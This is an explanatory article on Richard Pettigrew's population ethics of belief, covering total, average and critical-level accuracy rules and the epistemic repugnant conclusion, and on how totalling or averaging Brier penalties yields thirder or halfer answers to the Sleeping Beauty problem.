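# Pettigrew's population ethics of belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem

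## The question: how accuracy adds up when the number of beliefs or believers varies

The population ethics of belief is the part of epistemology that compares the value of bodies of belief of different sizes. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's paper *The Population Ethics of Belief: In Search of an Epistemic Theory X*, published online in 2016 and in the journal *Noûs* in 2018. Pettigrew asks which of two people has the better state of belief. Phoebe has very accurate opinions on one million propositions. Daphne has opinions on the same million and on 999 million more, but each of her opinions is only a little more accurate than inaccurate.

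The Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers have argued over since 2000, raises a similar choice. A coin toss determines how many times a person wakes up and forms a view about the coin. Anyone scoring her views for accuracy has to decide whether two accurate awakenings are worth twice as much as one, just as anyone comparing Phoebe with Daphne has to decide whether a thousand times as many opinions can make up for worse ones.

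### Credence and accuracy

The opinions at issue are credences, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A person who is 80 per cent sure of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A credence's accuracy is its closeness to the proposition's truth value, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. Pettigrew told the interviewer Richard Marshall that "accuracy" is a technical term here, only loosely tied to the everyday word. It is better to be more confident in truths and less confident in falsehoods.

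One of the most popular measures of this closeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth value. If it rains, the credence of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, it scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, so adding a minus sign turns the score into an epistemic utility, which is the value of a credence, or of a whole body of belief, from a purely epistemic point of view.

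The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that anyone with probabilistic credences expects those credences to score better than any others. The person with credence 0.8 in rain thinks there is a 0.8 chance of a penalty of 0.04 and a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 0.64, so she expects a penalty of 0.16. For any other credence x, she expects a larger penalty of 0.16 + (x − 0.8)², which is 0.20 for certainty and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Unsquared distance lacks this property. With that measure, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for her own credence and only 0.20 for certainty, so she would expect to do best by exaggerating her confidence.

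Unsquared distance has a worse fault, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. Suppose exactly one of three propositions must be true. A person with credence 1/3 in each gets a total penalty of 4/3, whichever is true. A person with credence 0 in each gets a penalty of only 1, although her credences together rule out every possibility. Squaring the distances reverses the order, because the first person's penalty falls to 2/3 while the second's stays at 1.

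Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, starts from the thought that the value of a thing of a certain kind is its nearness to the perfect thing of that kind. Perfect credences would give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, so the epistemic value of actual credences is their accuracy, meaning their nearness to the perfect ones. Pettigrew defends this view, called veritism, partly on the grounds that familiar laws of rational belief follow from it. For example, a person with credence 0.6 in a proposition and also 0.6 in its negation breaks the laws of probability. Her Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whether the proposition is true or false, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate in either case, with a total penalty of 0.50.

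Evidentialists hold instead that a credence should match the support the evidence gives it. Veritists reply that they can recover the principles of evidential support one at a time, by arguments like the one above. Christopher Meacham has objected that these arguments rest on different rules of rational choice, which may be incompatible. The dispute bears on whether accuracy is the only epistemic good, but the question about Phoebe and Daphne is hard even if it is.

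### Totals, averages and Theory X

Accuracy arguments usually compare different credences in a fixed set of propositions. But nobody has credences in every proposition, and people acquire new credences. For example, Brian Talbot notes in *Repugnant Accuracy* that philosophy often introduces people to questions they had never considered. A theory that explains rational belief by its value therefore needs to account for the value a new credence adds.

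Moral philosophers face the same difficulty when the number of people varies. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe population ethics as the study of ethical issues that arise when an action can change who will come into existence. Two simple theories dominate introductions to the subject. The Total View ranks populations by their total well-being, and the Average View ranks them by their well-being per person.

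Both views have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that the Total View leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. For example, two trillion people at a well-being level of 1 have more total well-being than ten billion people at a level of 100. The Average View avoids this conclusion but implies that a world with a single blissful inhabitant is better than a world of billions who are almost as happy. Parfit hoped for a theory free of all such results and called it Theory X. The PhilPeople abstract of *On Theory X and What Matters Most* (2022) describes the search for it as one of Parfit's greatest legacies. Pettigrew's subtitle indicates that he is looking for a similar theory for beliefs.

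The parallel is close because accuracy-first epistemology gives accuracy the role that a utilitarian gives to well-being. Jennifer Carr stated the two corresponding rules in *Epistemic Expansions* (2015), before Pettigrew took up the comparison. Both rules assume that each credence has its own epistemic utility. The total rule adds up these utilities over every proposition in which the person has a credence, and the average rule divides that sum by the number of those propositions.

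How the total rule ranks lists of different lengths depends on where zero lies. If every imperfect credence has negative value and no credence has positive value, each new uncertain opinion lowers a person's total, and someone with no opinions ranks above both Phoebe and Daphne. Talbot calls the credence that divides the accurate from the inaccurate "neutral". For a coin toss, it is intuitively 0.5. One way to give neutral credences a value of zero is to define the utility of a credence as 0.25 minus its Brier score. Adding a constant doesn't affect comparisons between credences in the same propositions or the average rule's rankings, but it can change the total rule's rankings when the lists differ in length.

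Carr's own example shows that total and average accuracy can change in opposite directions. Someone has credence 0.8 in a true proposition and, as the laws of probability require, 0.2 in its negation. She then considers a second matter and forms a credence of 0.6 in the truth about it and 0.4 in the negation. If neutral credences score zero, her total accuracy rises from 0.42 to 0.60 because the new credences are more accurate than neutral ones, but her average falls from 0.21 to 0.15 because they are less accurate than her old ones.

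Phoebe and Daphne are the same case on a vast scale. Pettigrew's description of them leaves their exact credences open, but suppose that Phoebe has credence 0.99 in each of a million truths and Daphne 0.51 in each of a billion:

| | Credences | Utility of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoebe | 1 million at 0.99 | 0.2499 | 249,900 | 0.2499 |
| Daphne | 1 billion at 0.51 | 0.0099 | 9,900,000 | 0.0099 |

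Daphne's total is about forty times Phoebe's, and it would still be larger if Daphne's credences were as low as 0.5003. Phoebe does far better under the average rule.

Daphne's win under the total rule is an instance of the epistemic repugnant conclusion, the claim that any good body of belief is worse than some much larger one whose credences are barely accurate. Talbot, who credits the point to Carr, illustrates it by comparing near-certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a huge number of faint inklings, each about whether there is a particle at some arbitrary point in space and time. The total rule ranks the inklings higher if there are enough of them, which Talbot thinks is obviously wrong.

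### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga introduced the Sleeping Beauty problem to the philosophical literature in *Analysis* in 2000, and David Lewis replied there in 2001. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but she can't tell the awakenings apart. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

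Elga's answer is 1/3 and Lewis's is 1/2, so their followers are called thirders and halfers. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) stresses that these names refer to methods more than to numbers, since other set-ups give other fractions. If the coin is biased and lands heads a quarter of the time, the halfer's method gives 1/4 and the thirder's gives 1/7.

When Beauty wakes, she is uncertain about what day it is as well as how the coin landed. "The coin landed heads" is an ordinary proposition, which describes the world and is true or false for everyone. "Today is Monday" is a centred proposition, whose truth depends on a centred world, meaning a possible world together with a person and a time in it. A credence in a centred proposition is a self-locating credence. Beauty has three centred worlds to consider: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after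 tails. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she still would not know whether it was Monday or Tuesday. It is also unclear whether objective chances apply to centred propositions, so she may have no known chance to match her credence to.

Elga argued from a principle that *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) quotes as "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Beauty cannot tell the two tails awakenings apart, so she should give them equal credence. Elga then noted that the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday awakening. If they told Beauty that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, as for any fair coin not yet tossed. She should therefore also give equal credence to Monday-and-heads and Monday-and-tails, so each of the three possibilities gets 1/3. Lewis rejected the step about Monday. He reasoned that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would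 wake whatever happened, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. He accepted the consequence that it should rise to 2/3 if she then learns that it is Monday.

Many such answers rely on two general principles that Nick Bostrom named. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule to reason as if you were a random member of a reference class within the actual world. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule to treat your existence as favouring worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person (heads) or a thousand people (tails) will come into existence, each in an identical closed room, and you find yourself in such a room. If you use only SSA and the reference class is the people in the rooms, your credence in heads is 1/2. Adding SIA gives tails a thousand times the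 weight and lowers your credence in heads to 1/1001. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, with awakenings in place of people, SSA alone gives a credence of 1/2, provided that the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, and adding SIA gives 1/3.

The probability calculus does not decide between 1/3 and 1/2. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) constructs a consistent probability space for each answer and concludes that Beauty needs a further criterion to choose. Accuracy is a natural candidate. Beauty incurs a penalty for an inaccurate credence in heads once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Adding the two tails penalties together leads to 1/3, while averaging them leads to 1/2.

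### Two populations

The Phoebe and Beauty cases differ in what is counted. Phoebe's and Daphne's states of belief are each a population of credences in different propositions. The comparison is between two states that someone might be in while the facts stay the same, and Daphne's billion opinions are part of the state being evaluated. In Beauty's case the proposition stays the same, but the number of occasions on which she has a credence in it varies, or, in the example of the closed rooms, the number of people who have one. Because she cannot tell one awakening from another, she has the same evidence and so the same credence each time. The coin determines how often that credence counts, and her second awakening is part of the world that the credence is about.

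Pettigrew's paper is about propositions. In the abstract, he compares a million of them with a billion and sets out to find the correct population ethics for credal states. He doesn't mention awakenings, numbers of believers or self-location there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also groups the paper with discussions of how to compare credences over different sets of propositions. So an answer to the question about Phoebe and Daphne doesn't commit anyone to halfing or thirding. A philosopher could add up accuracy over propositions and average it over awakenings, or do the reverse, unless some further argument links the two choices.

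## Pettigrew's search for a rule, and where it ends

Ranking Phoebe against Daphne means comparing opinions on different propositions. Carr noticed that such comparisons threaten the best-known result of accuracy-first epistemology, the argument that rational credences are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. The argument relies on dominance. One set of credences dominates another if it has higher epistemic utility however the world turns out. For example, credences of 0.5 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation dominate credences of 0.6 in each. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set on the same propositions dominates it, but no set on those propositions dominates a coherent one.

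### Carr's problem

Coherent credences lose this protection if we may compare them with sets of credences that cover additional propositions. Suppose utilities add up and the utility of a credence is 1 minus its Brier score, so that only a credence as wrong as possible has utility 0. Then almost any new opinion raises the total, and Carr points out that even absurd ones do. Someone with coherent credences who becomes certain of both a new proposition and its negation gains 1, because one of the two must be true. Her new set of credences is incoherent, but it dominates the old one.

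Giving neutral credences a value of zero, by defining utility as 0.25 minus the Brier score, doesn't remove the problem. Take a question with three possible answers, exactly one of them right. A person who had never considered it now gives each answer a credence of 1/3. The right answer contributes −0.194 to her total and the two wrong ones 0.139 each, so she gains 0.083 whichever answer is right. The formula in effect treats her earlier lack of opinion as a credence of 0.5 in each of three incompatible answers. Those credences are incoherent, so others can score better whichever answer is right. Carr suggests that having no opinion might instead count as having the least opinionated coherent credences, here 1/3 in each answer. But those credences depend on how one divides the possibilities. A person who has never thought about the colour of a car would count as having credence 1/2 in red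 if the options are red and not red, and 1/3 if they are red, blue and anything else.

Adding up penalties has the opposite effect. A person always does better by dropping an uncertain opinion, so she ends up with opinions only on matters she is certain of. Averaging has the same result, because a set of opinions made up only of certainties has a perfect average.

A game called Name Your Fortune shows how serious this problem is. *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) discusses a version in which God asks you to pick a whole number, and higher numbers are always better. If you pick 99, a critic can say that 100 would have been better, but this criticism fails because it applies to every choice. Pettigrew concludes that a dominated option is irrational only if one of the options that dominate it is itself undominated. Now suppose that a person can always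 improve her total by adding another proposition. Her possible states of belief are then like the numbers in the game, so the principle counts none of them as irrational, including credences of 0.6 and 0.6. If the supply of propositions is finite, the principle counts everyone who lacks an opinion on even one proposition as irrational.

Carr answers that only available alternatives count. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and can't entertain the possibilities for what seeing red is like. A larger state of belief that includes opinions on the matter may dominate hers, but she can't adopt it, and Carr thinks she is no more irrational than someone who fails to acquire a billion dollars spontaneously. People who could form an opinion and don't would still be irrational.

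Pettigrew's restriction is tighter. According to Talbot, Pettigrew holds that judgments of rationality should compare only bodies of belief about the same propositions, even if bodies of belief about different propositions can be ranked by value. Talbot isn't sure he agrees, but he notes that moral theories can include a similar restriction. A consequentialist can rank any two states of the world, including ones nobody can bring about, and still judge a person's act only against the other things she could have done.

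The restriction saves the argument for coherence, but it also limits what accuracy can explain. Carr thinks it is sometimes irrational to abandon a credence, for instance when one's evidence hasn't changed. Under Pettigrew's restriction, accuracy can't explain what is wrong with that, because the states before and after contain different propositions. Gaining propositions also raises a problem. According to *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, arguments that support the same norms for responding to new evidence support different norms for becoming aware of new propositions, some apparently too weak and others too strong. The restriction doesn't apply to Beauty's case, because her possible credences in heads all concern the same proposition.

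### The candidate rules

Whatever rationality requires, Phoebe or Daphne may still have the better state of belief. Talbot rejects the response that bodies of belief about different propositions can't be compared at all. An omniscient being is plainly better off epistemically than a person who is certain of one truth and has no other opinions. This isn't merely because the being has the same opinion and more besides, since it would still be better off than the person if it lacked a view on that one truth.

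The remaining candidates are formulas. In this illustration, the utility *u* of a credence is again 0.25 minus its Brier score, *n* is the number of credences, and all the propositions are true. Phoebe's credences are now 0.95 instead of 0.99, which gives rounder numbers, and Daphne's are still 0.51. The critical level of 0.1 and the constant of 1,000 in the table are arbitrary.

| Rule | Value of a body of belief | Phoebe | Daphne |
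|---|---|---|---|
| Total | sum of *u* | 247,500 | 9,900,000 |
| Average | (sum of *u*) / *n* | 0.2475 | 0.0099 |
| Critical level | sum of (*u* − 0.1) | 147,500 | −90,100,000 |
| Diminishing value | (sum of *u*) × 1,000 / (1,000 + *n*) | 247.3 | 9.9 |

Only the total rule favours Daphne, which is the epistemic repugnant conclusion again. The other rules avoid this result, but each has its own counterexample.

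Under the average rule, Phoebe's state is 25 times as good as Daphne's. But the rule also ranks the person who is certain of a single truth above someone whose credences in every contingent truth are just short of certainty. It also gives people a reason to stop thinking about things. The person in Carr's example, with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 on two separate matters, expects an average utility of 0.05. She would expect 0.09 if she gave up her opinions on the second matter, even though she thinks she is more likely right than wrong about it. In ethics, averaging gets some of its appeal from equality or fairness between people, but Talbot sees nothing comparable in how accuracy is spread over propositions.

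A critical level is the value a credence must exceed to add to the total. With the level set at 0.1, a credence in a truth has to be above about 0.61 to count in a person's favour. Daphne's credences all fall short, so her billion opinions make her far worse off than someone with none. But the rule also ranks adding one complete error above adding ten opinions that lean the right way. Adding a credence of 0 in a truth, the worst possible mistake, changes the value by −0.75 − 0.1 = −0.85, while adding ten credences of 0.51 in truths changes it by 10 × (0.0099 − 0.1) = −0.901.

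This adapts the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that some theories about populations rank adding a person with a terrible life above adding several people whose lives are worth living. Talbot, who credits Pettigrew with applying such results to credences, gives a version with the bar at a credence of 0.9. With the utilities used here, 472 credences of 0.89 in truths would then do more harm than being certain of one falsehood. Lowering the bar makes the trade less shocking but lets more mediocre opinions add value. Even with the bar at 0.1, the repugnant conclusion follows at a slightly higher credence, since 27 million credences of 0.62 would outrank Phoebe's million.

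With diminishing value, each credence contributes less as the body of belief grows. In the table's version, no number of credences of 0.51 can ever be worth more than 9.9, so nobody like Daphne can have a higher value than Phoebe. The discount has to depend on how many credences share the accuracy. If it depended only on total accuracy, as the diminishing value of money depends only on the amount, Daphne would still have the higher total and so the higher value. The problem is that new credences then reduce the value of the old ones. Someone with a thousand credences of 0.95 in truths has a value of 123.75. Adding ten credences of 0.51 in truths lowers it to 123.18, while adding a credence of 0 in a truth lowers it only to 123.31. The average rule gives the same ranking, with 0.2451 after the ten good credences and 0.2465 after the bad one.

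Discounting only new credences, and leaving old ones at full value, would make the order of learning matter. Talbot compares a person who starts with a vast number of trivial inklings and then learns all human wisdom with a person who learns the same wisdom from scratch. Under this rule, the first person gains less from the wisdom, which Talbot thinks is clearly false.

### Accepting the conclusion

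According to Talbot, Pettigrew ends up accepting the epistemic repugnant conclusion. Pettigrew argues that every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences, much as some moral philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, argue about the original repugnant conclusion in ethics.

Pettigrew argues by elimination, but Talbot says he didn't consider one of the options for beliefs. All four rules in the table count a credence's accuracy in the same way whatever the credence is about, and Talbot thinks this is the mistake. Some things are hardly worth knowing, such as the number of dust motes on a desk or the phone number that a stranger's grandparents had in 1972. Talbot calls such topics boring and proposes that accuracy about them has either no epistemic value or an infinitesimal amount, so small that no quantity of it adds up to the value of one accurate credence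 on an interesting topic. Ethicists can't treat lives this way, because it would mean that some people's lives, however good, have almost no value.

If Daphne's 999 million extra opinions are all boring and the million she shares with Phoebe are interesting, only the shared million count, and Phoebe wins by 247,500 to 9,900. If the extra opinions are interesting too, Daphne wins again under the total rule. Talbot offers two replies to such cases. One is that there may not be enough interesting propositions, since a rival with credences of 0.51 needs more than 25 million of them to beat Phoebe. The other is that the conclusion may be tolerable when everything concerned is worth knowing. His proposal therefore avoids the most embarrassing examples, like the inklings about particles, but doesn't settle how quality trades off against quantity in general.

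### What Talbot's solution does to coherence

Talbot himself presents the solution as bad news for accuracy-first epistemology. Let A be the proposition that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, and let B be the proposition that either A is true or there is a particle at some arbitrary location. B can't be less probable than A, so a person with credence 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B is incoherent. By the usual reckoning, credences of 0.55 in both would be better whatever the facts:

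| | Penalty for 0.7 and 0.4 | Penalty for 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B true | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| A false, B true | 0.85 | 0.505 |
| A and B false | 0.65 | 0.605 |

Suppose that A is interesting and true and that B is boring. Only the penalty for A matters, which is 0.09 for the incoherent person and 0.2025 for the coherent one, so the incoherent person is better off. Talbot proves that no other coherent pair of credences dominates the incoherent person's. When A is interesting and B is boring, a pair with a higher credence in A does worse if A is false, and a pair with a lower one does worse if A is true. Keeping 0.7 in A and changing only the credence in B doesn't help either. If boring accuracy has no value, the change gains nothing in worlds where B is boring. If it has an infinitesimal value, the change makes things slightly worse in some possible world.

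Defending coherence as beneficial on average, even if not always, requires probabilities for which topics are boring. If these are the person's own credences, they may be incoherent too. If they are the credences she ought to have, the defender must explain why those ought to be coherent, and many credences about what is boring are themselves boring. Talbot also considers a rule of treating every topic as interesting, which might protect people from misjudging what matters. Whether it does depends on the person and her surroundings. In an environment where only one proposition in 10,000 is interesting, she will nearly always be right when she dismisses a topic as boring, even if she fails to recognise 99 per cent of the interesting ones.

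The argument for coherence fails when the value of some accuracy can fall to nothing or next to nothing. If B always counted a tenth as much as A, credences of 0.67 in both would still dominate 0.7 and 0.4. Any fixed weight above zero, however small, preserves the argument as long as it is an ordinary number. But any such weight also brings back the repugnant conclusion, since enough boring opinions would then outweigh all human wisdom. A philosopher who accepts that conclusion, as Pettigrew does, can say that dust motes matter less than deep questions and still keep the argument for coherence. Talbot would call this self-defeating. He argues that rules that maximised the time people spend watching paint dry would have no authority over anyone, and that the same is true of rules that maximise a quantity in which faint inklings about particles can outrank wisdom.

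Fixed weights may still be too simple, because how much a topic matters can depend on how the world is. Levinstein (2018) argues in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* that ordinary accuracy measures stop being proper once importance varies between possible worlds. Suppose accuracy about a proposition counts four times as much if the proposition is true as if it is false. A person with credence 0.5 in it would then expect to do best with a credence of 0.8, although she has learned nothing. Counting awakenings also weights one outcome of Beauty's coin more heavily than the other.

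Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, replies with a measure that allows for such variation and is still strictly proper. This answers Levinstein's challenge more directly than Talbot's. The measure is also truth-directed, meaning that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves the score. So no topic can be entirely worthless, and an ordinary numerical scale doesn't include the infinitesimal values that Talbot allows.

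Talbot has since widened his attack, arguing that credences on some topics have at most infinitesimal value, whatever epistemic value turns out to be. In *The End of Epistemology As We Know It* (2024), he concludes that the standard norms of belief don't matter enough and need replacing. *Searching for Epistemic Norms that Matter*, a review of the book, compares those norms to the rules of chess, which don't need rewriting just because nobody cares how a pawn moves when no game is on. In the same way, norms aimed at accuracy could matter only where accuracy matters. The comparison works well for a person whose incoherent credences are all about dust motes. It helps less with A and B, where the question is whether a credence worth having must fit with one that isn't. A norm confined to interesting topics would not apply to that pair, and Talbot says it shouldn't.

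The review also suggests treating coherence as part of an account of what the evidence supports, which would leave open what people should believe. Coherence could then apply to every topic, including the boring ones. But Pettigrew wants to derive the principles of evidential support from the value of accuracy, so he would still need to explain why they hold for topics where accuracy has no value.

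## How totalling and averaging fix Beauty's credence

One can rank Beauty's possible credences in heads by accuracy without comparing bodies of belief of different sizes. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, worked out which credence has the lowest expected Brier penalty. The answer depends on how one combines the two penalties she incurs if the coin lands tails.

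### The two calculations

Suppose Beauty has credence *x* in heads every time she wakes. After heads she wakes once, with a penalty of (1 − *x*)². After tails she wakes twice, with a penalty of *x*² each time. The coin is fair, so each outcome has a weight of 1/2:

Expected total penalty = ½(1 − *x*)² + ½(*x*² + *x*²)

Expected average penalty = ½(1 − *x*)² + ½ × ½(*x*² + *x*²)

| Credence in heads | Penalty after heads | Penalty at each tails awakening | Expected total | Expected average |
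|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The expected total equals 3/2 × (*x* − 1/3)² + 1/3, which is lowest at the thirder's credence, *x* = 1/3. The expected average equals (*x* − 1/2)² + 1/4, which is lowest at the halfer's credence, *x* = 1/2. The total rule counts any error Beauty makes after tails twice, so she does best to lean towards tails, but averaging removes this double counting.

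The two rules give different credences only because the coin determines the number of awakenings. Kierland and Monton contrast Beauty with Alice, who has an opinion about a biased coin at two different times however it lands. Her total penalty is always twice her average penalty, so the same credence minimises both. If the researchers woke Beauty twice after heads as well, totalling and averaging would both give 1/2.

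The result doesn't depend on the Brier score. Write s(*x*, heads) and s(*x*, tails) for the penalties that some other strictly proper rule gives to credence *x* in heads after each outcome. The expected total is then

½ s(*x*, heads) + s(*x*, tails) = 3/2 × [⅓ s(*x*, heads) + ⅔ s(*x*, tails)]

The expression in square brackets is the penalty that someone with credence 1/3 in heads would expect for credence *x*. Because the score is strictly proper, only 1/3 minimises it. The expected average is ½ s(*x*, heads) + ½ s(*x*, tails), which only 1/2 minimises, for the same reason. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* uses a logarithmic score, which measures how surprised Beauty would be to learn how the coin landed. Minimising her expected surprise gives 1/3 if it is counted twice after tails and 1/2 if it is counted once.

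Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, extends the result to any number of possible worlds with any number of awakenings in each. Both methods start from the credence a person would have in each world if she ignored where in it she is. Minimising the expected average penalty leaves those credences unchanged, which Briggs calls the Halfer Rule. Minimising the expected total penalty leads to the Thirder Rule, which multiplies each world's credence by its number of awakenings and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the coin lands heads a quarter of the time, the Thirder Rule gives heads a credence of (¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2) = 1/7.

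### Rules in between

Totalling and averaging are two members of a larger family, and a short extension of the argument above covers the rest. Suppose that a rule values a world with *n* awakenings at *g*(*n*) times the average accuracy of those awakenings, where *g*(*n*) is some positive number. Beauty's expected penalty is then

½ *g*(1) s(*x*, heads) + ½ *g*(2) s(*x*, tails)

Dividing by ½(*g*(1) + *g*(2)) turns the two weights into probabilities without changing which credence is best. By strict propriety, the best credence in heads is the weight on heads:

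Best credence in heads = *g*(1) / (*g*(1) + *g*(2))

The total rule sets *g*(*n*) = *n*, which gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. The average rule sets *g*(*n*) = 1, which gives 1/2. If the second awakening adds half as much as the first, so that *g*(1) = 1 and *g*(2) = 1.5, the result is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Any credence between 1/3 and 1/2 is best under some rule that gives the second awakening some weight, but less than the first. A credence below 1/3 would require two awakenings to count for more than twice as much as one.

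The diminishing rule from the comparison of Phoebe and Daphne multiplies total accuracy by 1,000/(1,000 + *n*), so its *g*(*n*) is 1,000*n*/(1,000 + *n*). With only one or two awakenings, the discount hardly matters, and the best credence in heads is 0.3336, almost the thirder's answer. The discount matters much more in what Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, calls Extreme Sleeping Beauty, where tails leads to a million extra awakenings. Totalling lowers the credence in heads to 1/1,000,002, while the diminishing rule lowers it only to about 1/1,001. Further awakenings would barely lower the diminishing rule's credence, because *g*(*n*) never exceeds 1,000.

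Critical levels do not change Beauty's best credence, which remains 1/3. A critical level of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from her total epistemic utility after heads and 0.2 after tails, so she expects to lose 0.15 whatever her credence. If neutral credences have zero utility, then without a critical level she expects a total utility of 0.042 from a credence of 1/3 and 0 from a credence of 1/2. With the critical level, she expects −0.108 and −0.150, so the gap is the same.

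The same holds for any *g* and any constant added to the score of every awakening, since the constant contributes an amount that doesn't depend on *x*. Moving the zero point could reverse the total rule's ranking of Phoebe and Daphne, but Beauty's credence doesn't affect how often she wakes.

### Three awakenings and their weights

Beauty also has credences about what day it is. There are three awakenings she might be having, and each rule gives them different weights:

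| | Monday after heads | Monday after tails | Tuesday after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average rule | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The total rule gives each awakening the full probability of its world, 1/2, and rescaling the three weights to sum to 1 makes each 1/3. The average rule splits the tails world's 1/2 between its two awakenings, so each gets 1/4 and the heads awakening keeps 1/2. If a strictly proper scoring rule scores all of Beauty's credences together, her best credences are these weights. A totaller should therefore be 2/3 confident that it is Monday, and an averager 3/4.

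These are also the credences that SIA and SSA recommend. SIA makes the three possibilities equally likely, while SSA on its own gives tails a credence of one half and splits it equally between Monday and Tuesday. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* finds the same match for copies of a person when errors have a quadratic cost. Adding up the copies' costs leads to SIA, and averaging them leads to SSA.

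Averaging matches SSA when the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings in the experiment. Suppose it also contains eight ordinary days on which she is awake and knows she is not in the experiment. Her credence during the experiment then has one ninth of the weight in the average after heads, and two tenths after tails. Her best credence in heads is therefore (1/9) / (1/9 + 2/10) = 5/14, or about 0.36, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of ordinary days grows. SSA gives the same figures if it uses the larger reference class.

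Totalling still gives 1/3, because the accuracy of her beliefs on ordinary days adds the same amount to the total whatever she thinks in the experiment. *Anthropics and Fermi* makes this point generally, and suggests that averagers should count only estimates that are linked, so that choosing one means choosing them all.

All the calculations so far assume that Beauty's credences are linked in this way. Pruss (2025), in *Combining epistemic utilities*, drops that assumption for averaging. Suppose you are sure to exist, and you give equal odds to a world where you are alone and a world with 999 other people. You can change only your own credence, and its accuracy makes up the whole average in the small world but a thousandth of it in the large one. To maximise expected average accuracy, you would have to give the small world a credence of 1000/1001, although SSA gives it 1/2 if everyone is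 in the reference class and you have no further evidence about which person you are. Pruss calls this preference for small populations weird and notes that it matches none of the standard methods. So the match between averaging and SSA depends on a single choice setting the credence of everyone in the reference class who has the same evidence, as it does for Beauty's two awakenings.

### Averaging over what?

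Repeating the experiment reveals another gap in the average rule. Suppose the researchers run it twice, in successive weeks, with a new toss each time, and Beauty can't tell which week it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads in the current run? She might average over all her awakenings in both weeks:

| Tosses | Probability | Awakenings | Share in a heads run |
|---|---|---|---|
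| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |

With two runs, her best credence is the expected share, ¼(1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 5/12. It falls to about 0.39 with three runs and 0.35 with ten, and approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Averaging divides the total by the number of awakenings, which over many runs is almost certain to be close to one and a half times the number of runs. Dividing by a nearly constant number barely changes which credence is best, so averaging and totalling converge.

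She might instead average within each run and then combine the runs. Each run contributes ½ s(*x*, heads) + ½ s(*x*, tails), so her best credence is 1/2 however many runs there are. Totalling gives 1/3 for any number of runs, including one.

Bostrom defends a "hybrid" model that agrees with averaging over all awakenings. It gives Beauty a credence in heads of 1/2 for a single run, 5/12 for two and nearly 1/3 for three thousand. He argues for it by distinguishing actual awakenings from merely possible ones. In a single run, either all of Beauty's actual awakenings follow heads or none do. In three thousand runs, about a third of her actual awakenings almost certainly follow heads, and she can't tell which ones.

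In a version without a coin, Beauty lives for three thousand weeks, waking once in odd-numbered weeks and twice in even-numbered ones, with her memory erased each time. She knows that a third of her awakenings are in odd-numbered weeks, and Bostrom concludes that her credence that the current week is odd-numbered should be 1/3. Averaging within each week would give 1/2. Each odd-week awakening would then be twice as likely to be her current one as each even-week awakening, even though all the awakenings actually happen and she can't tell them apart.

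Averaging over all awakenings avoids that result, but it makes Beauty's credence depend on the researchers' other plans. If she learns on Sunday that they intend to run the experiment twice, her credence in heads on waking should be 5/12 instead of 1/2. The awakenings in the other run have the same effect as the ordinary days in the enlarged reference class.

### When Beauty learns that it is Monday

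Suppose Beauty learns, some time after waking in a single run, that it is Monday. A totaller's credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, because the two remaining awakenings have equal weight. Averagers disagree about what her credence should be. Kierland and Monton say it should be 1/2. Once she knows the day, there is only one awakening to score after each outcome, so a credence of *x* in heads has an expected penalty of ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*² whether she totals or averages.

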